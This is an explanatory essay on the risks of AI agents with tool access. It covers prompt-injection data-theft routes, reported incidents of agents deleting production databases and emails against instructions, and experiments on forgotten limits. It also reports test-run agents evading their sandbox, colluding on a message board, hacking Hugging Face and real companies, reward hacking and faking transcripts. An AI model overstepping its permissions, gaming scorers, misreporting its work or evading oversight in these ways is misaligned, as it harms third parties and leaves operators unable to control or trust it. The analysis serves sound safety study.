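An office assistant becomes more powerful when it gains tools that act, an open environment or higher-stakes work. Its action space stays the same if people in more countries use its tools, or if an AI wrote them. Across agents as a whole, though, wider use affects how far a fault can spread, and using AI to write tools affects how fast new ones appear. AI coding agents helped create 6% of the new servers in January 2025 and 62% of those in February 2026, so the supply of tools depends less and less on programmers'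 time.

The download figures are an imperfect measure of use. They count installations of a server, and Stein had no record of how often, if ever, agents then called its tools. The method also treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a browser server with 20 tools for clicking and typing counts 20 times as much as a server with one search tool, even if agents call both equally often. Some of the rise in action tools may therefore reflect the popularity of a few servers that bundle many of them. The census misses tools that companies build for internal use and many of the ready-made connections in chatbots.

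Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's API. Software engineering accounted for nearly half. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

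These findings are compatible with Stein's, because an agent can have a tool that deletes files and still spend nearly all its time reading them. But Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is most of the office assistant's job, so an average dominated by programming may not be a good guide to that assistant's actions. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic had to consider each one by itself because it couldn't reconstruct the longer tasks they belonged to.

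### Why combinations matter

An agent can do harm through a series of calls that each look harmless. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes the case of an agent that reads a file and then sends an email. The agent may have permission for both steps, but the contents of the file still leave the company. Someone who reviews the steps separately will find nothing wrong, because the theft is visible only in the flow of data between them. Harmless facts can also reveal a sensitive one when combined. For example, a burglar could use the travel dates in the owner's calendar and her home address in the staff list to work out when her house will be empty.

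The subtraction E(s) − A(s) can still handle such cases if the situation s includes everything the agent has read so far. A plain list of permitted tools is not enough, because it can't block email only when the assistant has just opened the salary file.

The programmer Simon Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), gave a simple rule for spotting the most dangerous combination. He warned against giving one agent all three of the following:

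- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside world

If an agent can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send data out, an attacker can use prompt injection to make it fetch the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to get an instruction to the agent, or no channel to get the data out. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), a large study of attacks on MCP tools, divides the relevant tools in almost the same way, according to whether they bring in outside text, reach private data or send data to the network.

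People can assemble the trifecta without noticing, because MCP encourages them to mix tools from different sources. Sometimes a single integration is enough. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which let an agent read public problem reports that anyone could file, open private code, and publish proposed changes that could include that code. A mailbox comes close too, since it holds private messages, strangers can write to it, and most mail tools can also send.

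Outward channels are particularly easy to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can send data out, even just by loading an image, because the data can be part of the image's address. When researchers reported such attacks on finished products, the vendors usually closed the outward channel, but no vendor can do that for a user who has combined one company's mail tool with another's browser.

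The rule against combining the trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who wants the assistant to delete records or pay a false invoice doesn't need to extract any information, so untrusted content and one suitable action tool are enough. An assistant can also leak private data without an attacker, for example by attaching the wrong file to an email.

### Counting the routes

The office assistant's three integrations already contain the trifecta several times over. Its private sources are the mailbox, the shared drive and the customer database. Suppose outsiders can get text to it in two ways, by emailing the firm or by uploading a document to a customer folder on the drive. Suppose it can also send data out in two ways, by email or by sharing a file on the drive with an outside address. A leak needs one private source, one outward channel and one untrusted input, so the number of possible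 routes is

3 × 2 × 2 = 12.

If the firm now adds a web browser, the assistant gains one outward channel, because it can send data to a website, and one untrusted input, because anyone can publish a web page. The number of routes becomes

3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

One integration has added more routes than the other three combined. An integration's effect also depends on what the firm has already connected. A fourth private source, such as the accounting ledger, would have added four routes before the firm connected the browser, but would add nine now. A manager who asks only whether each integration looks safe by itself will miss this.

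Because the numbers multiply, the total is zero if any of them is zero. An assistant with no outward channel has no leak routes, however much private data it can read. This is why Willison advises users to avoid the full combination but doesn't ask them to give up any particular tool.

These figures count routes, and going from 12 to 27 doesn't make a leak two and a quarter times as likely, because some routes may be almost impossible to use and others may be wide open. Many also share a step, so requiring approval before the assistant sends email would obstruct 9 of the 27. The count is useful mainly for measuring how much the firm has to check, since an attacker needs only one route that works.

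### What happens over many actions

The likelihood of trouble also depends on how much the agent does. If each action has the same small chance p of being a violation, and the actions are independent of each other, the chance of at least one violation in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose an assistant oversteps once in every 1,000 actions on average. The chance that it oversteps at least once is about 10% over 100 actions, 63% over 1,000, and more than 99% over 5,000. At 200 actions a day, it would reach 1,000 in a working week. To keep the weekly chance down to 1%, the firm would need an assistant that oversteps only about once in 100,000 actions. An error rate that would be excellent for a single email can therefore be too high for a whole mailbox, and every new integration gives the assistant more work to do.

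But the assumption of independence is doubtful, because an assistant that has misunderstood an instruction will probably misapply it to every customer on the list. The risk also varies with the circumstances. Ying and colleagues recorded no violations under some test conditions and violation rates of 55% or more under others.

Clustering of this kind changes the result a great deal. Suppose an assistant takes 1,000 actions a day. On 99 days out of 100 it commits no violations, but on the remaining day something has gone wrong and each action has a 10% chance of being a violation. The average is still 0.1% per action. The chance of a violation on any given day falls from 63% to 1%, but there are about 100 on the bad day. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent can take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices. A firm that has seen three months of faultless work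 may not be monitoring it closely.

Different firms' agents aren't independent of each other either, because many of them run on the same few language models. Stein notes that a fault in one widely used model would affect every agent built on it. A bad update to such a model could disrupt thousands of firms at once.

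## Accidents without an attacker: mistakes and forgotten limits

An agent can do serious damage even when nobody is attacking it and it has no goal that conflicts with its operator's. Suppose the firm keeps a practice copy of its customer database for trying out changes, and the manager tells the office assistant to "clear out the old test customers". She means the ones in the practice copy but doesn't say so. The assistant, whose credential works on both databases, connects to the live one, mistakes it for the copy, and deletes all 40 entries with "test" in the name, including a real customer called Testa Plumbing. The database erases deleted records immediately.

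This accident required an ambiguous order, a broad credential, a wrong guess about the system's state and an irreversible action. The live records would have been safe if the manager had named the database, the credential had worked only on the practice copy, or the assistant had checked which database it was connected to. If the database had kept deleted records for a week, they could have been recovered with little trouble.

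The best-known real accidents are similar, but ambiguous orders played a smaller part in them. In all three deletions below, the agent had instructions that should have stopped it.

### A token that could do more than its owner knew

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage their bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live (production) database, which those firms depended on, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. About a day later, the company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion step by step in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

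The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where programmers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found the API token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's API deleted the volume within nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

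When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Crane calls this a confession, but it's weak evidence of what went on in the model, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will write something plausible from the available record, whether or not that was the cause. One of the rules the agent admitted breaking also didn't cover the deletion. It banned destructive commands in git, the system programmers use to track versions of their code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. Whoever wrote the rule would have objected to the deletion but hadn't thought to ban it.

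The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the token and the request but disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token had full power. He writes that narrower tokens existed, and that this one had access to the whole account because the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Both men have a point. The narrowest token Abdelwahab lists covers one project, or one environment within it, so Crane apparently couldn't have had a token that only managed domains. But if the token had been limited to staging, the request might have been rejected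 when the agent guessed wrong.

The data also survived. Crane had believed the backups disappeared with the volume, but Railway kept separate disaster backups elsewhere, and on 27 April he announced, in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware, that the company had recovered everything. He couldn't have known this on the Saturday, when Railway, after more than 30 hours, still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

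Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website, as people usually did, had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the API, which carried out the same deletion immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

### Orders that did not hold

Nine months earlier, another coding agent, from Replit, had deleted a production database during a code freeze. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using the agent to build software and had ordered it to change nothing. In posts from July 2025 that LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that the agent had deleted the entire database and then told him that a rollback (restoring an earlier version) was impossible. The rollback worked when he tried it.

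Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options it had. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, but either way, an operator who believed the answer would have given up on data that still existed. An agent that has misjudged a system badly enough to wreck it may also misjudge the repair. According to Tom's Hardware, the Replit agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This statement calls for the same caution as the explanation Crane received.

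Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically. Until then, an agent developing software could reach live data, and only Lemkin's order protected that data.

In February 2026, an autonomous agent called OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, without her approval. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had followed such orders for weeks on a small test inbox, but it ignored this one when she connected it to her main inbox.

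Yue told the agent to stop from her phone, but it carried on. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote. The case would count only as a deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues use, because she could end it by reaching the computer. But her two safeguards, an order to wait and the ability to send a stop command, both depended on the agent following a message.

According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, her explanation is that the real inbox was large enough to trigger context compaction, which replaces an agent's long working history with a shorter summary. Compaction is needed because the harness gives the model the whole history at every step, and a model can take in only so much text. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is 100,000 words and the average email is 400 words long. The history would be full after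 250 emails, and the harness would have to summarise it before the agent could continue. A test inbox of 50 emails would never trigger compaction, so good behaviour in that test would not show that the agent is safe after compaction.

A summary can easily keep the task but leave out its limits. Ying and colleagues, whose study of unsafe sets came up earlier, suggest that this happens because a progress report lists what the agent has done and what remains to be done, and an instruction like "Don't delete anything yet" fits neither category. The agent may then continue sorting an inbox with no record of the order to wait.

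This fits Yue's case well, but it remains her inference. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, cite her case as showing that compaction can make an agent ignore its user's limits, which is more than her account can support. They also mention a rival explanation, that long inputs might weaken the effect of an instruction that is still there. In a study by Hadeliya and colleagues, models' refusal rate for harmful requests shifted by 30–70% once the input grew beyond 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

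### An accident caused by advice

In March 2026 an agent at Meta contributed to a serious data exposure. Meta's engineers have not published an account of it, as Crane did of his incident, so this description relies on journalists and a company spokesperson. According to The Decoder, which relayed a report by The Information, an employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without authorisation. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for nearly two hours employees could access sensitive company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta classified the incident as "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

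The spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled", NDTV reports. According to Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), Clayton also said that the post was labelled as a bot's work and that "the agent took no action aside from providing a response to a question". Clayton added that the accident wouldn't have happened if the engineer who followed the advice had known better or checked it.

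Meta is right about the last step, because a person exposed the data by acting on the advice. But the agent also acted when it posted on the forum, and it did so without authorisation if The Information's account is correct. If the agent had lacked a tool for posting, its answer would have stayed with the engineer who asked for it. That engineer might have spotted the mistake, or might have pasted the answer into the forum without reading it.

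The case supports Bengio's point that a system can do harm through the people who read its text. The agent needed no credentials for the systems involved, because an employee who had them did the work. The usual defence, as Clayton mentioned, is a check by someone competent, but employees are less likely to make that check after an agent has been right many times.

### Why nobody knows how often this happens

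We can learn very little from these cases about how common such accidents are. Three became news because the people affected wrote about them on X, and the fourth because someone talked to a reporter. A firm that loses a week of data to an agent and restores a backup has no reason to tell anyone.

Collections of incidents can miss accidents that happen in ordinary use. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) gathers 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026. Twelve took place in evaluations, six in internal tests and three in training or evaluation environments that had reached public services. Only one, a production database deletion in July 2025, happened in ordinary use. This doesn't show that such accidents are rare, because Bouke included an incident only if the developer, an evaluator or a public body had reported it. That rule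 probably explains why PocketOS, Yue's inbox and Meta's exposure are missing. AI companies write formal reports about their tests, but a company that makes car rental software has nobody whose job is to write them.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on press reports and so has broader coverage, but an AI system writes its summaries, and they need checking. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back. It also reports that the agent fabricated data to cover up its error, a much more serious charge than a wrong guess about rollbacks. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) calls the agent "rogue", and its published summary omits Meta's objection. Counts of these entries by category would reflect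 such judgements as well as the facts.

A rate also needs a denominator, and no collection counts the tasks that agents completed without trouble. The Agent Incident Registry, a 2026 project that matches real failures with tests for them, leaves out failure rates by design, according to Bouke. To learn what makes an accident more likely, researchers have to run the same task many times and change one thing at a time.

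### Testing what happens when an agent loses its limits

Ying and colleagues did this in FORGE-BENCH, a simulated workplace in which no real system is at risk. They gave five models from 2026 ordinary tasks such as sorting a mailbox, moving a meeting or preparing a software release. Each task came with limits, and each could end safely, if necessary by asking a person or reporting that the work was blocked. The researchers varied three things independently:

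- **Pressure:** whether the task had a tight deadline or a similar source of urgency.
- **Lost limits:** whether, partway through, a summary that omitted the limits replaced the agent's working history.
- **Unsafe opportunity:** whether the agent gained a tool that could carry out a forbidden action.

That gives eight combinations. With six tasks, five models and five repetitions of each, the main experiment had 1,200 runs, and follow-up experiments brought the total to 1,800. A program checked each run for violations. These are the violation rates in the main experiment, with 300 runs behind each figure:

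| | No unsafe action available | Unsafe action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits still in view | 0% | 9% |
| Limits lost | 0% | 55% |

The zeros in the left-hand column result from the experiment's design, so the finding is in the right-hand column. When a forbidden action was available, losing the limits raised the violation rate about sixfold. Pressure had a much smaller effect. With the limits lost and a forbidden action available, it raised the rate from 49% to 61%, though one of the five models had a slightly lower rate under pressure.

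One of the six tasks closely resembles Yue's. The agent had to go through a mailbox without deleting any message, present a list, and wait for confirmation. In one run the summary dropped this limit and the agent deleted three messages. The published totals imply that the five models broke the limit in 31 of the 50 runs in which they had lost it and could delete messages, and in none of the 50 in which it was still in their context. These results show that compaction, the cause Yue suspected, can lead to such deletions, but they don't prove that it emptied her inbox.

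Ying and colleagues then ran ten new tasks under the worst conditions, with pressure, lost limits and an unsafe tool. Agents broke their limits in 62% of 250 runs. When the researchers repeated the runs with the limits left in view and everything else the same, they recorded no violations. With 0 violations in 250 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, but the difference from 62% is far too large to be chance.

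The last experiment tested whether compaction itself or the loss of limits caused the violations. On four tasks, agents committed no violations when they kept their full history or when their summary repeated the limits. When the summary left the limits out, the violation rate was 87%. This is higher than the earlier 62% because the experiment reused runs from the four tasks with the highest rates among the previous ten. The 87% therefore describes the tasks where forgetting does the most harm, and it is less useful than the finding that agents with a good summary committed no violations.

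In one example from the study, an operator told the agent to prepare a rollback after a failed software update, but not to carry it out without the release owner's approval. The faulty summary kept the aim of restoring the service and added that "a direct rollback target is available". The agent carried out the rollback. A new employee who received the same note might well have done the same, so it seems harsh to call this misbehaviour. The researchers had deliberately put the fault in the harness that wrote the summary. Their summaries also pointed towards the forbidden action to some extent, which may have raised the rate at which agents took it.

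Without the limits, violation rates in the ten new tasks still varied widely among models, from 30% for the most cautious to 92% for the least. In a task about abusive accounts, the summary described the accounts as ready for enforcement. One model asked whether to suspend them, while another suspended all five. Asking before taking drastic action gives some protection even when the rule has been forgotten.

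The study doesn't show how often ordinary compaction drops an operator's limits, because the researchers decided when that would happen. Forgotten limits could be a leading cause of accidents if real harnesses lose them once in 20 summaries, but would be a minor cause if it happens once in 10,000. So none of the study's figures can be used to estimate how often agents overstep in real use.

### Violations with the rule still in view

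The study's abstract mentions only the 0% from the later tasks, but the 9% in the table represents 28 runs in which an agent broke a limit it could still read. The published totals imply that all 28 came from a single task, in which the agent had to recover a missing file using only its own laboratory's resources. That task produced 78 violations, but only 50 of its runs involved both lost limits and an unsafe tool. At least 28 of the violations therefore happened with the limits in view, and 28 is the total number of such violations in the whole experiment.

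If the permitted methods failed in this task, the agent was supposed to report that it was blocked. By the same arithmetic, with the limits in view and an unsafe tool available, two models fetched the file from a forbidden source in all ten of their runs, a third did so in eight, and the other two never did. Forgetting can't explain these violations, because the agents could still read the limits they broke to finish the job.

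An experiment with older models found much more of this behaviour. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) built a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. They gave the same requests to two models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, first as chatbots that could only answer in text and then as agents with a tool for transferring money. The rules stayed in the prompt throughout.

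In one example, a user asked for a transfer of $2,000 and described it as an internal correction. As a chatbot, the model refused and cited the limit. With the tool, it made two transfers of $1,000. The share of runs in which an agent made or attempted a forbidden transfer depended heavily on how the user put the request:

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
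| Ambiguous wording | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Claims an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools causes the violations. Their comparison of the 85% with perfect compliance in text is weaker than it looks, because a chatbot can't transfer money. Its rate of forbidden transfers is zero by design, like the zeros in FORGE-BENCH. The fair comparison is with unsafe advice in text. Llama gave none, so the change in its behaviour is striking. Mistral gave some in up to 18% of cases for two kinds of request, although the abstract describes both models as fully compliant. For emergency requests, Mistral broke the rules equally often with and without the tool.

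Another of the paper's findings may be a counting error. Half of the runs with tools used a version of the bank that blocked forbidden transfers, and half used a version that allowed them. For requests that required arithmetic, Yu and colleagues report that Llama attempted a violation in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%, and they credit the blocking with the difference. But the 41% comes from the version with no blocking. They also give the sample size as 50 runs per condition in one place and 100 in another. If Llama broke the rules in 41 of 50 runs in each version, the total would be 82 attempts and 41 completed violations in 100 runs. The gap would then show only that transfers were blocked in half of the runs.

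The study is good evidence that a model can refuse to do something in conversation and then do it when it has the tool, but the percentages shouldn't be applied to the agents that firms use now. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and Mistral 7B is very small by today's standards. The requests were also deliberately difficult and all concerned money transfers.

### What the two experiments say about access

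The two studies appear to disagree. In both, agents could take a forbidden action and could see the rule against it. FORGE-BENCH recorded violations in 9% of such runs in its main experiment and in none of the later runs, while Yu and colleagues recorded violations in up to 85%.

Better models probably account for part of the difference, but the tasks differed too. In the simulated bank, the user asked for something the rules forbade, so the agent had to either break the rules or refuse the user. In most FORGE-BENCH tasks, the agent could do everything the operator wanted and stay within its limits. The exception was the task with the missing file, where three of the five recent models broke the rule nearly every time. Instructions therefore seem to work fairly well when the agent can obey them and still complete its task, and much less reliably when obeying them means failing at it. If a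 firm lets its assistant issue refunds but tells it never to exceed £100, the assistant is probably most likely to break that limit when a customer is owed more, such as £150.

Bouke offers a simple way to relate such results to access. At any given step, the chance of an unauthorised effect is

e = a × b,

where a is the chance that the agent attempts something outside its authority and b is the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. Losing the limits raises a. A read-only credential or a bank that rejects large transfers lowers b, and if b is zero, it doesn't matter how large a is. The operator often has no good way of finding out a, since it varies with the model, the wording of the request and whatever the last summary left out. By contrast, the operator can usually look up what a credential allows, although Crane's experience shows that people don't always do so, or don't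 find the answer.

Suppose the office assistant handles 1,000 tasks a month, a forbidden action is within its reach in 200 of them, and compaction has dropped the limits in ten of those 200. At the rates in the main FORGE-BENCH experiment, those ten tasks would produce five or six violations. The other 190 would produce none if they resembled the mailbox task, or about 18 if they resembled the experiment's mix of tasks. Better summarising would prevent only the five or six. Putting half of the forbidden actions out of the assistant's reach would roughly halve the total in either case. The task counts are invented and the test rates are no guide to real ones, but the comparison holds whenever violations have more than one cause.

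Restrictions that block most forbidden actions can also hide how often an agent attempts them. Bouke describes a 2026 test of coding agents in locked-down environments, in which a strict policy blocked at least one action in 33% of 2,051 trials. Some of those attempts may have been innocent, since an agent can run into a restriction it didn't know about. But a firm that tracks only damage won't learn that its agent keeps trying, and may loosen the restrictions because nothing has gone wrong. Even among safety evaluations, only 11 of the 102 that Bouke audited fully recorded blocked attempts separately from successful ones.

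Neither experiment compared agents that had few tools with agents that had many. FORGE-BENCH added or withheld a forbidden action, and Yu and colleagues compared a transfer tool and a logging tool with no tools. The experiments therefore don't show that an agent with 30 integrations is more inclined to overstep than an agent with three, though the agent with 30 does have more ways for a lapse to cause an accident.

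Choosing a model with a good safety record is an uncertain substitute for limiting what the agent can access. Li and colleagues ranked 12 models on four agent-safety tests, which covered harmful requests, prompt injection and goals pursued at the expense of rules. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). They also found that such tests mostly cover outside pressure, such as an attacker or a harmful request, and pay much less attention to failures that begin inside the agent, such as a lost instruction. A model that ranks well for resisting attackers may therefore still empty an inbox after a bad summary.

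## Agents that break limits to finish a task

In a simulated workplace built by Ying and colleagues, three of five recent models took a missing file from a forbidden source in nearly every run, although they could still read the rule against it. No attacker had told them to do this, and it served only to finish the task. In 2026, agents that AI companies were testing also broke limits to finish tasks on the open internet, and some broke into the systems of real organisations.

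Much of this behaviour is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The boat-racing program that circled for points was an early case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a recent case in which an agent had to recreate a software package. The agent found a previously unknown flaw in its testing interface, used it to copy the original package, and submitted the copy for a high reward. Its chain of thought (text in which a model works through a problem before acting) includes a question about whether this was allowed, then moves on.

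A high reward strengthens whatever behaviour earned it, including cheating that nobody noticed. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, described below. It found that attempts to find hidden files, inspect system settings and test the limits of tools had become more common as training went on. OpenAI thinks the training reinforced this behaviour and may have made the model more likely to try similar things later.

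### Why an impossible task makes forbidden routes attractive

An agent whose only goal is to finish a task has more reason to break a rule when the permitted route is less likely to work. Suppose the permitted route works 95% of the time and a forbidden one works 60% of the time. The agent then has no reason to break the rule. If the task is so hard that the permitted route works only 1% of the time, the forbidden route is 60 times as likely to succeed. If no permitted route can work, even a forbidden route with a one-in-a-thousand chance is better, unless the agent gets some credit for reporting that it can't finish the task. An agent could learn to act this way without calculating the odds. If its training included many such tasks and rewarded only results, this behaviour would have earned the most reward.

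More access gives an agent more forbidden ways to finish a task. If each way independently has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 14% with three ways and 79% with thirty, and a persistent agent with a large budget can try them all. If an AI office assistant can't open the folder with the price list and has nowhere else to look, it has to report failure. Every mailbox, drive or browser that the firm connects is another place where it might find a password.

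One remedy is to reward models during training for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI says it is expanding this kind of training.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag.

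Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other.

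OpenAI meant most of the agents to work alone and without internet access. During training in May and June, agents found ways around both restrictions and began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but when the agents' activity brought the service down on 4 July, the people in charge of the response didn't know about the messages. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI resumed its tests.

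Wijk and colleagues give both 7 and 8 July as the start of the test runs that led to the attack, but the later events have firmer dates. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up a new message board and asked for help. On 10 July another agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the rest. Agents gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and spread to others on 12 July. Activity on the board fell sharply towards the end of 13 July.

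Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and heard that they already had been.

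By then agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data and acquired credentials for the company's messaging platform. They had also broken into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the board. But over 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack took part in it. Whether an agent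 took part seems to have depended more on whether it found the board than on how willing it was to break rules.

Some agents did refuse. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and left. Another correctly reasoned that it shouldn't harm infrastructure outside its task, and paused. It resumed when a fellow agent posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline, treating the message as permission even though the other agent had no more authority than it did.

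### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) had reported at the end of July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, but within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. They had concluded from the research paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also read their transcripts, the logs of what they had done, and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness.

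OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. It also says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. The two accounts are compatible if the search for solutions led agents onto the internet and worry about the scorer then made them continue the attack.

The worry was groundless because OpenAI's own version of the test checked only the flag, so none of this improved the agents' scores. Some agents had also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked results from tool calls. These were small trials, and the reasoning behind them was always about deceiving the scorer, never people, though anyone relying on the same log would also have been misled.

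Some agents on the board ran experiments because the results might help others, even though the experiments were likely to ruin their own task. Reward hacking alone doesn't explain this, since an agent that wants only its own high score would have little reason to do that. OpenAI traces the cooperation to training in which agents learn to work in teams, and suspects that the habit spread to agents that were meant to work alone. It also found that some agents stopped reasoning about their tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

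The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of motive. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and obtained what they believe were the transcripts behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Three people could not read that many transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from their report. It set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and they studied mainly the last week. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

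### Access left open by mistake

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth. In all four, the model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open.

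Opus 4.7's task was to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web address. In four runs it attacked the real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Its reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real each time. Anthropic added in September that the model had also deleted records.

Mythos 5, a more capable model that Anthropic supplies only to selected partners, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. It had needed a phone number to open an email account, and tried to pay for one by looking for cryptocurrency and using credentials for payment services. Those attempts failed,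 and it stopped looking for money once it found an email provider that didn't require a number. This is a small real example of an agent seeking money because it would help with its task, as Bengio and colleagues predict.

The third model was an internal research model. When it couldn't reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real. Anthropic at first saw this as encouraging, but it later reran the model from several points in the transcript, and in most reruns the model continued the attack.

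The fourth incident happened in January 2026, before the others, and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that the model gained administrator access to a third party's system, changed settings and read personal information. The model had tried to abandon the task when it found that its target was unreachable, but Anthropic says it had no way to do so. The lack of a safe way to quit seems to have mattered as much as the open connection.

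After its first search missed this case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of them from outside its hacking tests, and found nothing else of similar severity. This second search relied on automated filters, and on Claude itself to read the 9.2 million transcripts they flagged, so it could have missed something.

### Access given on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 hacking tests on seven models between 25 and 28 July, and deliberately left internet access open to see what the models could do. AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the Mythos 5 cases at nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a few connected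 efforts by one agent, so they weren't 19 separate attacks. AISI also may not have tested the two models under the same conditions, so the figures don't show which is worse, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

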